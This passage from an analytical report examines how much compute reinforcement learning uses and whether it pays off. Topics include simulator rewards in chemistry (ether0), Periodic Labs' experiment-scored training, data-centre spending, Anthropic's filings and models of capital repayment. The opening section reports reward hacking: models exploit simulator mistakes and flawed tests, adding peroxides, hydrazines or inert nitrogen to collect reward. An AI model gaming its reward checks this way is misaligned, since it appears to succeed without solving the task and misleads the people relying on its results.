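Models can exploit a simulator's mistakes just as they exploit flawed software tests. Suppose one in 1,000 proposed molecules has a desired property, and a simulator passes all of these but also 1% of the others. Out of 100,000 proposed molecules, it would pass 100 with the property and 999 without it, so about 91% of the rewards would go to molecules without the property.

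A simulator can be 99% accurate on ordinary molecules and still be a poor source of reward, because the model learns to produce the unusual molecules that the simulator scores too highly. Further training makes this worse if these molecules share a feature that is easier to produce than a real solution.

Narayanan and colleagues saw this in their early experiments. When a task required a certain number of oxygen atoms, the model used peroxides to reach that number. When it had to make a molecule more soluble, it added hydrazines. White told Latent Space that the model also added nitrogen gas, which chemists can buy but which takes no part in the reaction.

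White eventually built a catalogue of purchasable compounds to close the loopholes. The researchers also rejected any molecule with a ring or small group of atoms absent from their collection of known molecules. This rule prevented many absurd answers, but it may also exclude new chemistry that would work.

Improving the simulator is another option, but it may require many more chips. In *Reinforcement learning, deterministic chaos, and scaling simulation*, learnycurve argues that each equal gain in precision multiplies the compute needed. If that holds in chemistry, the simulator could easily need more compute than the model learning from it.

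White doubts that more computing power would be enough because, in his view, standard methods do not model the world correctly. For example, researchers have to simulate water at 330 kelvin (57°C) to make it behave as it does at room temperature. Real catalysts also contain impurities and irregular boundaries that are too complicated for density functional theory (DFT).

### Periodic Labs: experiments as the reward

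Periodic Labs avoids the problem by using real experiments to score its models. Liam Fedus, a former vice-president of research at OpenAI, and Ekin Doğuş Çubuk, who led materials research at Google DeepMind, founded the company in 2025. Çubuk's team at DeepMind had predicted 2.2 million new crystal structures, but predicting a material does not show that anyone can make it. Periodic's long-term goal is a superconductor that works at high temperatures.

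Contrary Research, which profiles start-ups for investors, describes the process the company is automating. A model reads the scientific literature and runs quantum-mechanical calculations to choose promising materials. Robots then mix powders and heat them in a furnace, simple tasks that existing machines can do cheaply. Instruments measure the result, and the measurement becomes the reward, even if it disagrees with the simulation.

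The experiments also provide data that text can't supply. Published values for the energy needed to form a material are too unreliable to train a good predictor, and researchers rarely publish failed attempts. Periodic can record its own failures and train on them.

But experiments are slow. The last stage of ether0's training scored 1.3 million rollouts. A laboratory that makes and measures 100 samples a day would need more than 36 years to test that many, and one that handles 1,000 a day would need more than three and a half years. If each experiment cost $20, the total would be about $27 million, at least 240 times the cost of renting the chips for that stage.

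Waiting for results is a separate problem that more robots cannot solve. ether0's last stage had 434 training steps, each starting from the model the previous step produced. If mixing, heating and measuring took two days per step, running the steps in sequence would take 2.4 years, however many furnaces the laboratory had. The company could overlap the steps, but some of the results would then be out of date.

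Extra chips can make up for some of this by letting the model run more simulations or reason for longer before choosing an experiment. Periodic also plans to use them to reuse its results in mid-training. But once the model has made the best choice it can from the available data, more compute adds little until the next results arrive. An investor in this kind of AI therefore has to pay for furnaces, robots and instruments as well as chips, and the total may be large even if the data centre is small.

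It is too early to tell whether the approach works. By March 2026 Periodic reportedly had customers in the semiconductor industry and some revenue, but Contrary Research attributes investors' interest to this early business rather than to a scientific breakthrough. The founders don't know how well training on superconductors would transfer to magnets. If it transfers poorly, each class of material will need its own experiments.

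The most important results in medicine take even longer. If each phase 2 trial took 27 months and a model needed ten rounds of results in sequence, those rounds would take more than 22 years. Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives a similar example of a new diet, which is easy to propose but takes years to test.

Expert ratings would be quicker, but FutureHouse found that using people's judgements of hypotheses as a reward didn't work. White said the raters paid attention to tone and practical detail rather than to how the answer would change the world.

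### The case for general models at every stage

Drug discovery may use little compute today because its specialised models are limited in what they can do, and the field may eventually need more. General models could help scientists read research, plan experiments, analyse data and design trials, as well as choose molecules.

FutureHouse's Robin system is an early example. *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* (Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues, 2025) describes three agents that work together. Crow reviews the literature, Falcon evaluates possible drugs and Finch analyses experimental data.

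The researchers used Robin to look for treatments for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Crow's review suggested helping certain cells in the retina clear waste. People tested ten molecules that Robin proposed, and Finch found one that had this effect. Robin then proposed a second set of molecules and an experiment on gene activity to find out why the first one worked. The best molecule in the second set was ripasudil, which doctors already use to treat glaucoma.

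Robin went from idea to submitted paper in two and a half months, and *Nature* published the paper in May 2026. Nature Asia reports that Robin uses two general models, OpenAI's o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.7. Rodriques and colleagues mention no RL training for Robin itself, so RL contributed mainly through the general models, which their developers had trained with it. FutureHouse paid to use these models and did not have to buy a large cluster to train its own.

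Specialised models may still be needed despite Robin's success. Narayanan, Braza and colleagues (2025), in *ether0*, argue that agents are limited by their underlying models and that some scientific problems need models trained specifically for them. Robin also still needed people to carry out every laboratory experiment. According to The Scientist's *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness*, Robin's developers acknowledge that ripasudil needs further validation and that the discovery was not yet a bold, novel leap by AI.

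Trial design could be a more valuable use of general models, since trials account for about 60% of the cost of an approved drug before the cost of capital. Sertkaya and colleagues expect substantial savings from adaptive trials, which researchers can change as results arrive, and from biomarkers, measurements that can stand in for slower outcomes. General models might help researchers design these trials and choose the biomarkers. Halving the cost of phase 3 would save more than raising phase 1 success to 90%, but there is no evidence yet that AI has produced savings on that scale. Even if a model plans a trial quickly, patients still need time to respond to the drug.

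Du accepts that language models will speed up science and may build better simulators, but thinks medicine will still need specialised models, automated laboratories and years of data collection, which leading AI companies are not set up to provide. This makes it risky to rely on a general buildout alone, though specialised work could still grow.

Isomorphic Labs' fundraising suggests how quickly the use of compute in drug discovery could grow. The company raised $5 billion in November 2026, before any of its drugs had entered trials. It plans to spend the money on models, infrastructure and drug development, so its compute budget is only part of the total. But if it spent a fifth of the money renting GPUs at $3 per GPU-hour, it could rent about 38,000 for a year, 37 times as many as Eli Lilly has in its cluster.

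Drug companies could also afford to use general models heavily. Spending $1 million on AI agents for every candidate entering laboratory tests would add about $12 million, or 2%, to the cost of each approved drug. The agents would pay for themselves if they raised the phase 2 success rate by about 1.5 percentage points.

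## The data centre commitments of 2026: who pays and what the machines do

Five technology companies planned to spend up to $828 billion on capital projects in 2026, according to *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), and four of them account for most of that total. Capital spending is money for things that last several years, such as buildings, chips and power equipment. The $5 billion that Isomorphic Labs raised for drug design would cover a little over two days of the five companies' planned spending.

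| Company | Planned capital spending, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Amazon | about $220 billion |
| Alphabet (Google's parent company) | up to $205 billion |
| Microsoft | about $170 billion |
| Meta | up to $145 billion |
| Total | up to $740 billion |

Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon plan about $725 billion of capital spending in 2026, about 80% more than the roughly $410 billion they spent in 2025 (Tom's Hardware, 2026).

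Companies have also signed contracts for later years. Stanciuc (2026), in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion*, reports Bloomberg's October count of these commitments by Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle. About $1.3 trillion is for future leases, some lasting 30 years, and $1.9 trillion is for other orders, including equipment, energy and construction. Alphabet has committed more than $1 trillion, nearly eight times as much as a year earlier, and Meta has committed more than $800 billion.

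The count includes items unrelated to data centres, such as Meta's consumer hardware and content licences at Alphabet and Amazon. But it leaves out existing leases and debt, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026) notes in *AI基建掀起军备竞赛*. Adding the commitments to capital spending would count some purchases twice, because chips on order in October become capital spending when they arrive.

### How much of the computing power goes to RL

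No large company publishes what it spends on RL. An outsider can make a rough estimate by starting with all the AI chips in the world and working out how many the leading laboratories use, how many of those are used for research, and how much of that research is RL.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five laboratories were using in December 2025, measured in Nvidia H100 chips or their equivalent. The last column compares these figures with the estimate in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that 16 million H100 equivalents were running worldwide.

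| Laboratory | H100 equivalents (90% interval) | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million (1.25–2.19) | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million (1.01–2.55) | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million (0.84–1.72) | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million (0.61–1.64) | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million (0.55–0.70) | 4% |
| Total | 6.13 million | 38% |

The world total is uncertain because Epoch AI does not know how long buyers take to install chips. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2025, but if installation takes six months, only about 12 million were running. The five laboratories' share would be 31% of the 20 million sold, or 51% of the 12 million running. Other chips are used to select posts and advertisements for social networks, run smaller developers' models, or work on images, biology and robotics.

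OpenAI divided its 2025 compute about evenly between research and serving customers. Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research compute that year and $2.7 billion on serving, according to Epoch AI, so research took 60%. The research share has probably fallen since. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026 and expected to spend $19 billion on research, which would be 38% of the total.

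Final runs take only a small part of research compute. Denain and Wu estimate the share at 9.6% for OpenAI, 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai. MiniMax's share is high partly because the company also makes video models, one of which took about 40% of its final-run spending. Leaving out the video models' final runs lowers the share to 12.2%, but this is a minimum because Denain and Wu could not also remove video research from the total.

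RL's share of research spending is the weakest part of the estimate, so the table uses three cases from earlier in the report.

- **Low:** RL uses 5% as much arithmetic as pretraining, about what Kourabi and Patel reported for Alibaba's Qwen team. At twice the cost per FLOP, it takes 9% of the combined bill.
- **Middle:** RL uses a third as much arithmetic as pretraining, the division that Ord's slopes imply. At 2.5 times the cost per FLOP, it takes 45%.
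- **High:** RL uses as much arithmetic as pretraining, as in xAI's chart for Grok 4. At three times the cost per FLOP, it takes 75%.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five laboratories' share of world AI compute | 31% | 38% | 50% |
| Research's share of their compute | 40% | 50% | 60% |
| RL's share of research | 9% | 45% | 75% |
| **All RL, as a share of world AI compute** | **1.1%** | **8.6%** | **22.5%** |
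| Final runs' share of research | 9.6% | 12.3% | 22.6% |
| RL in final runs, as a share of world AI compute | 0.1% | 1.1% | 5.1% |
| All RL, as a share of $828 billion | $9 billion | $71 billion | $186 billion |
| RL in final runs, as a share of $828 billion | $0.9 billion | $9 billion | $42 billion |

The calculation assumes that RL accounts for the same share of experiments as of final runs, that capital spending is divided among uses in the same proportions as existing chips, and that RL outside the five laboratories is negligible. The low and high cases each combine three or four assumptions that push the estimate in the same direction, so the true figure is probably nearer the middle. Even in the high case, more than three-quarters of the spending has to earn its return from something other than RL training.

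But RL also increases demand for chips after training, because it makes longer answers worth paying for. Suppose one answer in ten uses 30 times as many tokens as an ordinary answer, which is Ord's estimate for early reasoning models. Ten answers then use as many tokens as 39 ordinary ones, and the extra tokens account for 74% of the compute used to serve customers. In the middle case, that is 14% of world AI compute, or about $117 billion of the capital spending, which is more than RL training accounts for. If only one answer in 50 is that long, the figure falls to about $58 billion.

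Most of the return on RL therefore has to come from customers who pay for longer answers. If a laboratory trained an excellent reasoning model but could not sell its output, it would have far more idle chips than it had used for its RL runs.

### What the laboratories earn

Anthropic's accounts are the best public evidence of whether customers are paying enough. In October 2026 the company filed an S-1, the document the US securities regulator requires before a company sells shares to the public. The table compares Anthropic's figures for the first half of 2026 with 2025 figures from press reports. OpenAI's revenue comes from *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, in the newsletter capefearadvisors, and OpenAI's cloud spending comes from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026).

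| Laboratory and period | Revenue | Compute cost | Compute cost per dollar of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | $13.1 billion | $16.3 billion | $1.25 |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.5 billion | $6.8 billion | $1.51 |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $16.3 billion | $8.9 billion | $0.55 |

The sources may define compute costs slightly differently, but that would not explain an improvement as large as Anthropic's. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, reports a half-year operating loss of $693 million and the company's first positive cash flow from operations, $3.9 billion. Most of the $80.7 billion net loss came from an accounting charge for the increased value of notes that investors can convert into shares.

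In the third quarter, Anthropic's revenue rose 47% to $17.0 billion, after growing 144% in the second quarter, and an operating profit of $974 million turned into a loss of $567 million. The company attributed the loss to $5.0 billion of compute bought on short-term contracts, which cost much more than long-term ones, and $2.0 billion of charges for matching charitable donations (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Without the donations, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that price cuts and discounts also took about $600 million off revenue between the two quarters.

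Anthropic has signed long-term contracts committing it to spend about $895.4 billion over roughly two decades, nearly all of it on compute and infrastructure. That is about 13 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. Equal annual payments would be about $45 billion, or two-thirds of that revenue. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*), enough to cover almost three years of these payments with no revenue.

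The cheaper contracts are also riskier. Dina (2026) reports in *'We must pay Google the difference'* that an earlier draft of the filing described compute that Anthropic largely could not cancel. A company that rents by the month loses money when prices rise but can stop renting when customers leave. Anthropic is giving up that freedom for a lower price, which makes sense only if it is fairly sure of its future revenue. It now faces the risk Amodei warned about, that growth arrives a year late.

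None of these accounts shows how much of the revenue came from RL. Epoch AI reports that demand in 2026 grew especially fast for coding and agents, where RL has the clearest results. RL is therefore a likely cause of much of the growth, but a better base model would attract the same customers.

### Borrowing and falling share prices

The cloud companies used to pay for data centres out of the cash their businesses produced. Free cash flow, which is what remains of that cash after capital spending, has turned negative at Alphabet and Meta, as it did earlier at Oracle. Oracle expects positive free cash flow again in 2028 and, according to IT之家, plans to use supplier credit and customer prepayments until then. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* projected in June that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake the cash from their operations in the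 third quarter.

Companies are borrowing to fill the gap. Reuters reported in late November that the largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026 (*Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*, 2026). The Bank of England called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warned that trouble in one part of it could spread more easily to others.

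Anthropic's contracts show how data centre funding can be circular. The company has promised Google's cloud business about $121.3 billion, up from the $114.5 billion it stated a week earlier. Google needs income like this to pay for its data centres. Anthropic gets nearly half its revenue through cloud marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. If Anthropic's sales fell short, Google could lose part of its marketplace income and its largest tenants could become less able to pay, at the same time as Google's own leases came due.

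Investors became more cautious in the autumn. The Next Web (2026), in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*, reports that the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5% on November 5 to 24,315, about 12% below its October record. Chip makers fell further, with their main index losing a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St. (2026) in *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month*. Xinhua reported that the Nasdaq was at 24,187 after another drop on December 4, close to its level a month earlier.

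These falls do not show that RL has stopped working, because investors were also worried about interest in AI products, borrowing, and whether the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow construction. But lower share prices make it more expensive to raise money by selling shares, which matters most to laboratories that still depend on outside investors. In August, an Epoch AI study of Anthropic had concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of frontier compute. Anthropic's cash supports that conclusion for the next year or two, but it is less secure for commitments that run into the 2040s.

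### Nesov's projection for the years after 2028

In *Slowdown After 2028* (2025), Vladimir Nesov, who writes on the forum LessWrong, works out what would happen to compute if RL disappointed, starting with the cost of the largest system available to train one model.

| Year | Largest training system | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 100,000 H100 chips | $4–5 billion |
| 2026 | 400,000–500,000 Blackwell chips | $22–28 billion |
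| 2028 | If the trend continues | $140 billion |
| 2030 | If the trend continues | $770 billion |

From 2022 to 2026, the computing power of AI training systems grew about 3.55 times a year, mainly because companies spent more. Nesov considered $140 billion just about plausible, but doubted that anyone would pay $770 billion unless AI had become a transformative commercial success. Once budgets stop growing, computing power grows only as fast as chip performance per dollar, about 1.4 times a year. At these rates, it would grow about 2,000-fold from 2022 to 2028, and the next 2,000-fold increase would take another 22 years.

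RL matters to the projection because pretraining may run out of text. Models with only a small fraction of their parameters active save compute but need more text. Nesov estimates that such a model, trained on the 2028 system, would need about 1,400 trillion tokens, so a developer with 100 trillion tokens of natural text would have to repeat them 14 times, with diminishing benefit. RL produces its own training data, so it could use the machines when pretraining cannot. But if RL only brings out what the base model can already do, neither pretraining nor RL is a good reason to build the next system.

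In the spring of 2025, Nesov saw no public evidence that RL kept working beyond a modest scale or transferred to tasks far from competition mathematics and code. Cursor's long runs and OpenAI's new mathematical results have since weakened the doubt about scale, but doubt about transfer is still reasonable because Cheng and colleagues found little of it in smaller models.

Companies have also become willing to spend more than Nesov expected. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta each planned to spend more than $140 billion in 2026, though that money pays for much more than one training system. The $770 billion system still looks out of reach, since it would cost more than the four companies together planned to spend that year.

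Readers of the essay questioned how sharp the slowdown would be. One suggested that chip makers would cut their large profit margins if demand weakened. Nesov replied that even removing 60% of a system's cost would shorten the 22 years by less than three. The same reader thought chip production could keep growing by a factor of 1.3 a year while the hardware improved by a factor of 1.2. Compute would then grow by a factor of 1.56 a year, and the next 2,000-fold increase would take about 17 years. Another reader expected AI progress to lag behind compute, so a compute slowdown by 2029 would become obvious only in 2031 or 2032.

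Epoch AI projects a similar slowdown without assuming that RL fails. OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold a year through 2025, while the world's grew about threefold. If OpenAI and Anthropic together had 20% of the world's AI compute and kept growing fourfold a year, they would have about 80% within five years. After that they could grow only as fast as chip production. To keep growing fourfold, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion. Epoch AI expects progress to continue even then, because steady spending would add chips each year and the chips would keep improving.

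Successful RL can therefore postpone the slowdown only if it brings in enough income to pay for ever larger systems. Builders have to decide whether to build before they know if it will. Meta's Hyperion site takes four or five years to build and should be ready in late 2029 or 2030, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*. Nesov expects the main uncertainty about RL to clear up by 2028, when most of the money for such a site will already have been spent.

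### Whether customers could use the idle machines

Defenders of the buildout answer that owners can switch chips from training to serving customers. SpaceXAI did something similar in 2026. According to Epoch AI, it rented all of its Colossus 1 data centre, the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s, and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic for up to $15 billion a year. Nesov puts the full cost of a large H100 system at about $45,000 per chip. At that price, 300,000 H100s would cost about $13.5 billion to build, less than the maximum rent for one year.

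Epoch AI suspects that Anthropic paid well above the usual price. Anthropic had reason to, because chips were scarce and the average price of a GPU-hour rose about 30% in the early months of 2026. The deal is good evidence that one owner can find a tenant during a shortage, but weaker evidence of what would happen if every laboratory gave up RL at once.

In the middle case above, RL uses 8.6% of world compute, and the five laboratories use 19% to serve customers. Moving all the RL chips to serving would increase serving capacity by 45%. If demand grew as fast as Anthropic's revenue did in the third quarter, customers would need the extra capacity within about three months. If demand grew by only 5% a quarter, using it all would take nearly two years. In the high case, serving capacity would more than double, and at 5% a quarter the surplus would last almost four years. Slow growth is the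 more relevant assumption, because a failure of RL would remove one of the main reasons for customers to buy more.

Chips lose value even when they are idle. A one-year rental of an H100 cost about $3 an hour in 2023 and a little over $2 by late 2024, according to Epoch AI's documentation. If new chips provide 1.4 times as much computing power per dollar each year, the owner of an old chip has to cut its price by about 29% a year to compete. The table shows the rent from one H100 over five years if it is never idle. The last row starts at $1.40 an hour, 30% below $2.

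| Starting price per hour | Five years' rent at a constant price | Five years' rent if the price falls 29% a year |
|---|---|---|
| $3.00 | $131,000 | $75,000 |
| $2.00 | $88,000 | $50,000 |
| $1.40 | $61,000 | $35,000 |

The owner has to recover about $45,000 per chip, plus electricity, staff and interest. At a constant price, the owner recovers the construction cost in all three rows. If prices fall, an owner who starts at $2.00 barely recovers it, and one who starts at $1.40 loses money. A surplus would therefore hurt owners most if it came soon after they bought their chips.

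Older machines may also be unsuited to newer models. According to *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform*, a standard server with eight Nvidia chips has 0.6 to 1.4 terabytes of fast memory, while newer systems link 14 terabytes or more. The largest models, with trillions of parameters, run more slowly or at higher cost on the small servers. A reader objected that DeepSeek serves its V3 model from groups of 320 chips spread over 40 servers, so engineers can work around the limit. Old chips will therefore probably keep some customers, but at a lower price.

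Nesov also describes an arrangement that avoids much of this problem. New hardware arrives in stages, and the first part may come online up to a year before the rest. This first part is too small to serve a larger model to every customer, so a developer can use it for RL and then serve the finished model on the same kind of hardware once the rest arrives. The chips are still nearly new when they start to earn money. The plan works only if the new model attracts enough customers.

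Companies spread the cost of equipment over the years they expect to use it, so much of the cost of their chips has not yet been deducted from reported profits, as Lair (2026) explains in *Big Tech Spent Over $1 Trillion on AI*. If the four largest spenders wrote off their $740 billion for 2026 evenly over six years, their profits would fall by $123 billion a year, compared with $185 billion a year over four years. Both figures are too high because the spending includes buildings, which last longer than chips, but the difference between them is nearly twice Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

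## How much capital a narrow use and a general one could each repay

Chips that lose their value within a few years have to earn back their cost quickly, so the size of a worthwhile buildout depends on how much income its uses produce each year. A simple formula gives a rough estimate:

K = p × s × V / c

- K is the capital that a use can be expected to repay.
- V is the value it creates each year if it succeeds, counting everyone who benefits.
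- s is the share of that value that AI suppliers collect.
- c is the yearly charge on capital, as a fraction of the original cost. It covers depreciation, a return for investors, and power.
- p is the chance of success.

Suppose suppliers receive 20% of the value a use creates and need yearly revenue equal to 30% of their capital to repay it. If a narrow use worth $50 billion a year succeeds, suppliers receive $10 billion a year, enough to repay about $33 billion of capital. If general automation worth $5 trillion a year succeeds, they receive $1 trillion a year, enough to repay about $3.3 trillion. A $3 trillion buildout for general automation therefore needs a 90% chance of success to break even on average.

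A $30 billion investment in the narrow use would need the same 90% chance of success to break even. Under the formula, a narrow use can repay only a limited amount of capital, but it isn't safer at every level of investment. Its advantage is that a developer may be able to serve it for much less than that limit. If the narrow use needs only $10 billion, it breaks even with a 30% chance of success.

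### Replacing the examples with published estimates

Epoch AI estimates that a large American cloud company pays about $8.5 billion a year to own and run a data centre with one gigawatt of computing equipment. It puts the capital cost at about $44 billion per gigawatt, and dividing the first figure by the second gives a c of about 19%. The lifespan of the chips matters most. If they last three years instead of the longer period Epoch AI assumes, the yearly cost rises to $13 billion and c to 30%. If they last seven, c falls to 16%. Contract prices are similar. *Musings on Reported Cost of Compute (Oct 2025)* (2025) suggests that a deal for Google's chips could mean about $12 billion a year for 1.2 gigawatts, or about $10 billion per gigawatt.

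But suppliers' revenue also has to cover researchers, sales staff and other costs. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, includes these costs by assuming that operating expenses take half of revenue. EconoTimes' *Model Puts Mature Revenue Need at $3.55 Trillion for U.S. AI Capacity* (2026) reports the October version of his model, in which the United States invests nearly $9 trillion from 2025 to 2032. To earn 10% on that investment, the industry would eventually need $3.55 trillion of revenue a year, or about 39% of the amount invested. If only a third of revenue remained after operating expenses, it would need $5.38 trillion a year. If equipment lasted three years instead of six, it would need $5.7 trillion a year, or about 63% of the amount invested.

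A cruder method gives a similar answer. *AI's $1.5T Question* (dcahn) doubles Nvidia's yearly data centre revenue to cover buildings and other equipment, then doubles it again to allow for a 50% margin. One year of spending then requires $1.5 trillion of revenue over the equipment's life. Spread over five years, that revenue is 40% of the original cost each year. At this rate, the general example repays $2.5 trillion, so a $3 trillion buildout would lose money even if success were certain.

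Estimates of V differ far more. The economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to raise productivity by about 0.7% over ten years. A gain of that size on world output of about $110 trillion would be worth $0.8 trillion a year and repay about $0.5 trillion of capital on the original assumptions. At the other extreme, *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) estimates that Amodei's "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would produce $52 trillion a year, treating it as 300 million extra workers who each produce $175,000.

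Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, explain how a powerful technology could still have a modest effect. They model the tasks in an economy as dependent on one another, so the slowest ones hold back the rest. If AI made steps that take up 20% of a job instantaneous, for example, the worker could finish only 25% more jobs in the same time. In their model, automation raises output above its previous trend by 4% by 2040 and 19% by 2060. At today's level of world output, these gains would be worth $4.4 trillion and $21 trillion a year. Their results are preliminary, partly because they used ChatGPT to estimate how many tasks machines already do.

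The table changes one input at a time in the general example, starting from V = $5 trillion, s = 20%, c = 30% and certain success.

| Input | Range | Capital repaid | Highest result divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly value, V | $0.8 trillion to $52 trillion | $0.5 trillion to $35 trillion | 68 |
| Suppliers' share, s | 10% to 100% | $1.7 trillion to $17 trillion | 10 |
| Yearly charge, c | 63% to 16% | $1.6 trillion to $6.3 trillion | 4 |
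| Chance of success, p | 25% to 75% | $0.8 trillion to $2.5 trillion | 3 |

The range for s, 10% to 100%, is based on Ivezic's calculation in *Paying for AI Data Centers Takes 250M Jobs. US Has 159M* (2026) that AI companies need $2.5 trillion a year. That corresponds to the work of 25 million or 250 million people, depending on how much of AI's value the companies keep. If each job is worth $100,000 a year, they keep 100% in the first case and 10% in the second. The upper end is unrealistic because customers would gain nothing by buying. The range for p, 25% to 75%, uses the chances Wachter and Wachter assume for two further jumps in AI productivity by 2030 and for at least one. They chose these values to represent maximum uncertainty, not as forecasts.

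V therefore matters most, but its timing also matters. A gain that arrives in 2060 cannot repay the cost of chips bought in 2026, which will be scrap by then.

For the next few years, revenue is a better guide because it measures s × V directly. Sacra estimates that Anthropic's annualised revenue reached $80 billion at the end of October 2026, and Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026) puts OpenAI's at $40 billion in August. Together, these revenues would repay about $400 billion of capital at a 30% charge, or $300 billion at 40%. The five largest builders planned to spend up to $828 billion in 2026 alone. Those builders also earn money from AI in other ways, such as better advertising, so the comparison overstates the gap. Anthropic's revenue had also risen nearly ninefold since the end of 2025.

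Forecasts for the next five years still show a large gap between the revenue AI needs and the revenue it is expected to earn. The consulting firm Bain thinks the industry will need $6 trillion a year by 2031, according to The National's *AI industry needs to earn $6 trillion by 2031* (2026). Bain expects uses it can identify today to bring in $1.2–1.8 trillion, McGeever (2026) reports in *You Won't Believe How Much Revenue AI Titans Need To Haul In*. That expected revenue is a third to a half of the revenue in Van Nieuwerburgh's model, which covers American data centres alone. The research firm Gartner finds a similar gap in total revenue through 2030. It thinks data centres need $8.5 trillion over that period and will get at most $3.6 trillion, according to Hong (2026) in *The AI boom is nearly $5 trillion short of paying for itself*.

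These gaps show that the buildout's return depends heavily on products that do not yet exist. They do not prove that it will fail, because nobody can list all the future uses of a general technology. dcahn's *AI CapEx Now Hinges on Deus ex machina* argued in 2025 that nothing short of artificial general intelligence (AGI) could justify the spending then proposed. A reader objected that much weaker AI might be enough. If AI agents cut the world's $55 trillion wage bill by 1% and raised output by 3%, the gain would be about $3.9 trillion a year. At s = 20% and c = 30%, that would repay $2.6 trillion of capital.

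The narrow example's $50 billion a year is generous for drug discovery if AI only makes existing research cheaper. Raising the phase 2 success rate by half would save about $100 million per approved drug. At a round 50 approvals a year, that would be worth $5 billion a year and repay only $3.3 billion of capital. Santoro (2026) argues that AI has so far contributed little to the trials. Investors who put $5 billion into Isomorphic Labs must therefore expect more or better drugs, not just lower research costs.

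### Broad automation or research

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue that most of AI's value will come from doing ordinary work across the economy and relatively little from research and development (R&D). They start their case in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025) with growth accounting, which divides past economic growth among its causes.

American labour productivity grew by about 1.9% a year between 1988 and 2022. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics attributes about 0.2 percentage points of this to privately funded R&D. Erdil and Barnett estimate that public research contributed about as much, which brings R&D's total share to roughly a fifth. About half of the growth came from giving workers more equipment, and much of the rest from better management, learning on the job and the spread of existing knowledge. Companies' spending fits this pattern,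 since they spend about $5 trillion a year on capital investment and $1 trillion on R&D.

They also compare how much output responds to each input. A 1% increase in labour raises output by about 0.6%, roughly five times as much as a 1% increase in R&D. If AI added the equivalent of 10% more workers, American output would rise by about 6%, or $1.9 trillion a year. Adding 10% to R&D would raise it by about 1.2%, or $380 billion.

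This supports a larger buildout for general automation, but also shows why research may be a better use for a limited number of chips. Erdil and Barnett say the economy spends about 20 times as much on labour generally as on R&D labour, so adding 10% to all labour is a much larger job than adding 10% to R&D labour. If the fivefold difference in output applies to these two kinds of labour, each extra dollar of R&D labour produces about four times as much output as a dollar of labour generally. But most of that gain goes to people other than the company doing the research, so research may still repay less capital.

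Erdil and Barnett also doubt that reasoning models will automate science early, as many people expect. They judged that only six of 14 tasks in a medical scientist's job require abstract reasoning alone. The others involve laboratory work, managing projects or dealing with people. They argue that by the time AI could do the whole job, it could also do many other jobs, where far more of it would be used.

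Critics replied that the historical figures describe research done by people. Scientists take decades to train, can concentrate for only a few hours a day and read one another's work slowly. If AI removes these limits, past growth may understate the value of automated research. Erdil and Barnett also pointed out that better coding tools had not dramatically sped up research. That evidence is now weaker, since many observers credit AI agents with part of Anthropic's faster progress since late 2025.

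AI research may also be easier to automate than medicine. It needs little physical work, faces few regulations and employs highly paid people, so even expensive AI could be worth using. A few excellent ideas can make up for many failures in research, whereas in surgery every operation needs to go well. If automated AI research makes chips and models much better, it could create much of the value later earned through broad automation, even if it is a small part of total spending. Erdil and Barnett expect shortages of computing power for experiments to limit this feedback loop between better AI and faster research. One critic pointed out that they considered software improvements but not AI-driven improvements in chip design, which could ease the shortage.

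Jones and Tonetti's history partly supports both sides. They find that if American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, nearly all the productivity growth up to 2023 that didn't come from extra labour and capital would have disappeared. This favours broad automation over a few isolated uses. But the machines kept improving because people kept inventing better ones, so research and automation are not independent sources of value.

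Erdil and Barnett have a commercial interest in the question, since their company Mechanize sells tasks for training AI to do ordinary work. This is a reason to be more careful with their judgements about which jobs AI will learn first, but not to reject the growth accounting, which uses public statistics.

### Benefits that suppliers cannot collect

Another objection to Erdil and Barnett is that output is a poor measure of what people gain from medicine. Each year, a new treatment might give a million patients one more year of healthy life. If a healthy year is valued at an illustrative $100,000, the benefit would be $100 billion a year. If the drug cost $20,000 per patient and the AI supplier received a tenth of sales, the supplier would earn $2 billion a year. Those earnings would repay less than $7 billion of capital, although the benefit to patients could justify more than $300 billion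 before trial and manufacturing costs.

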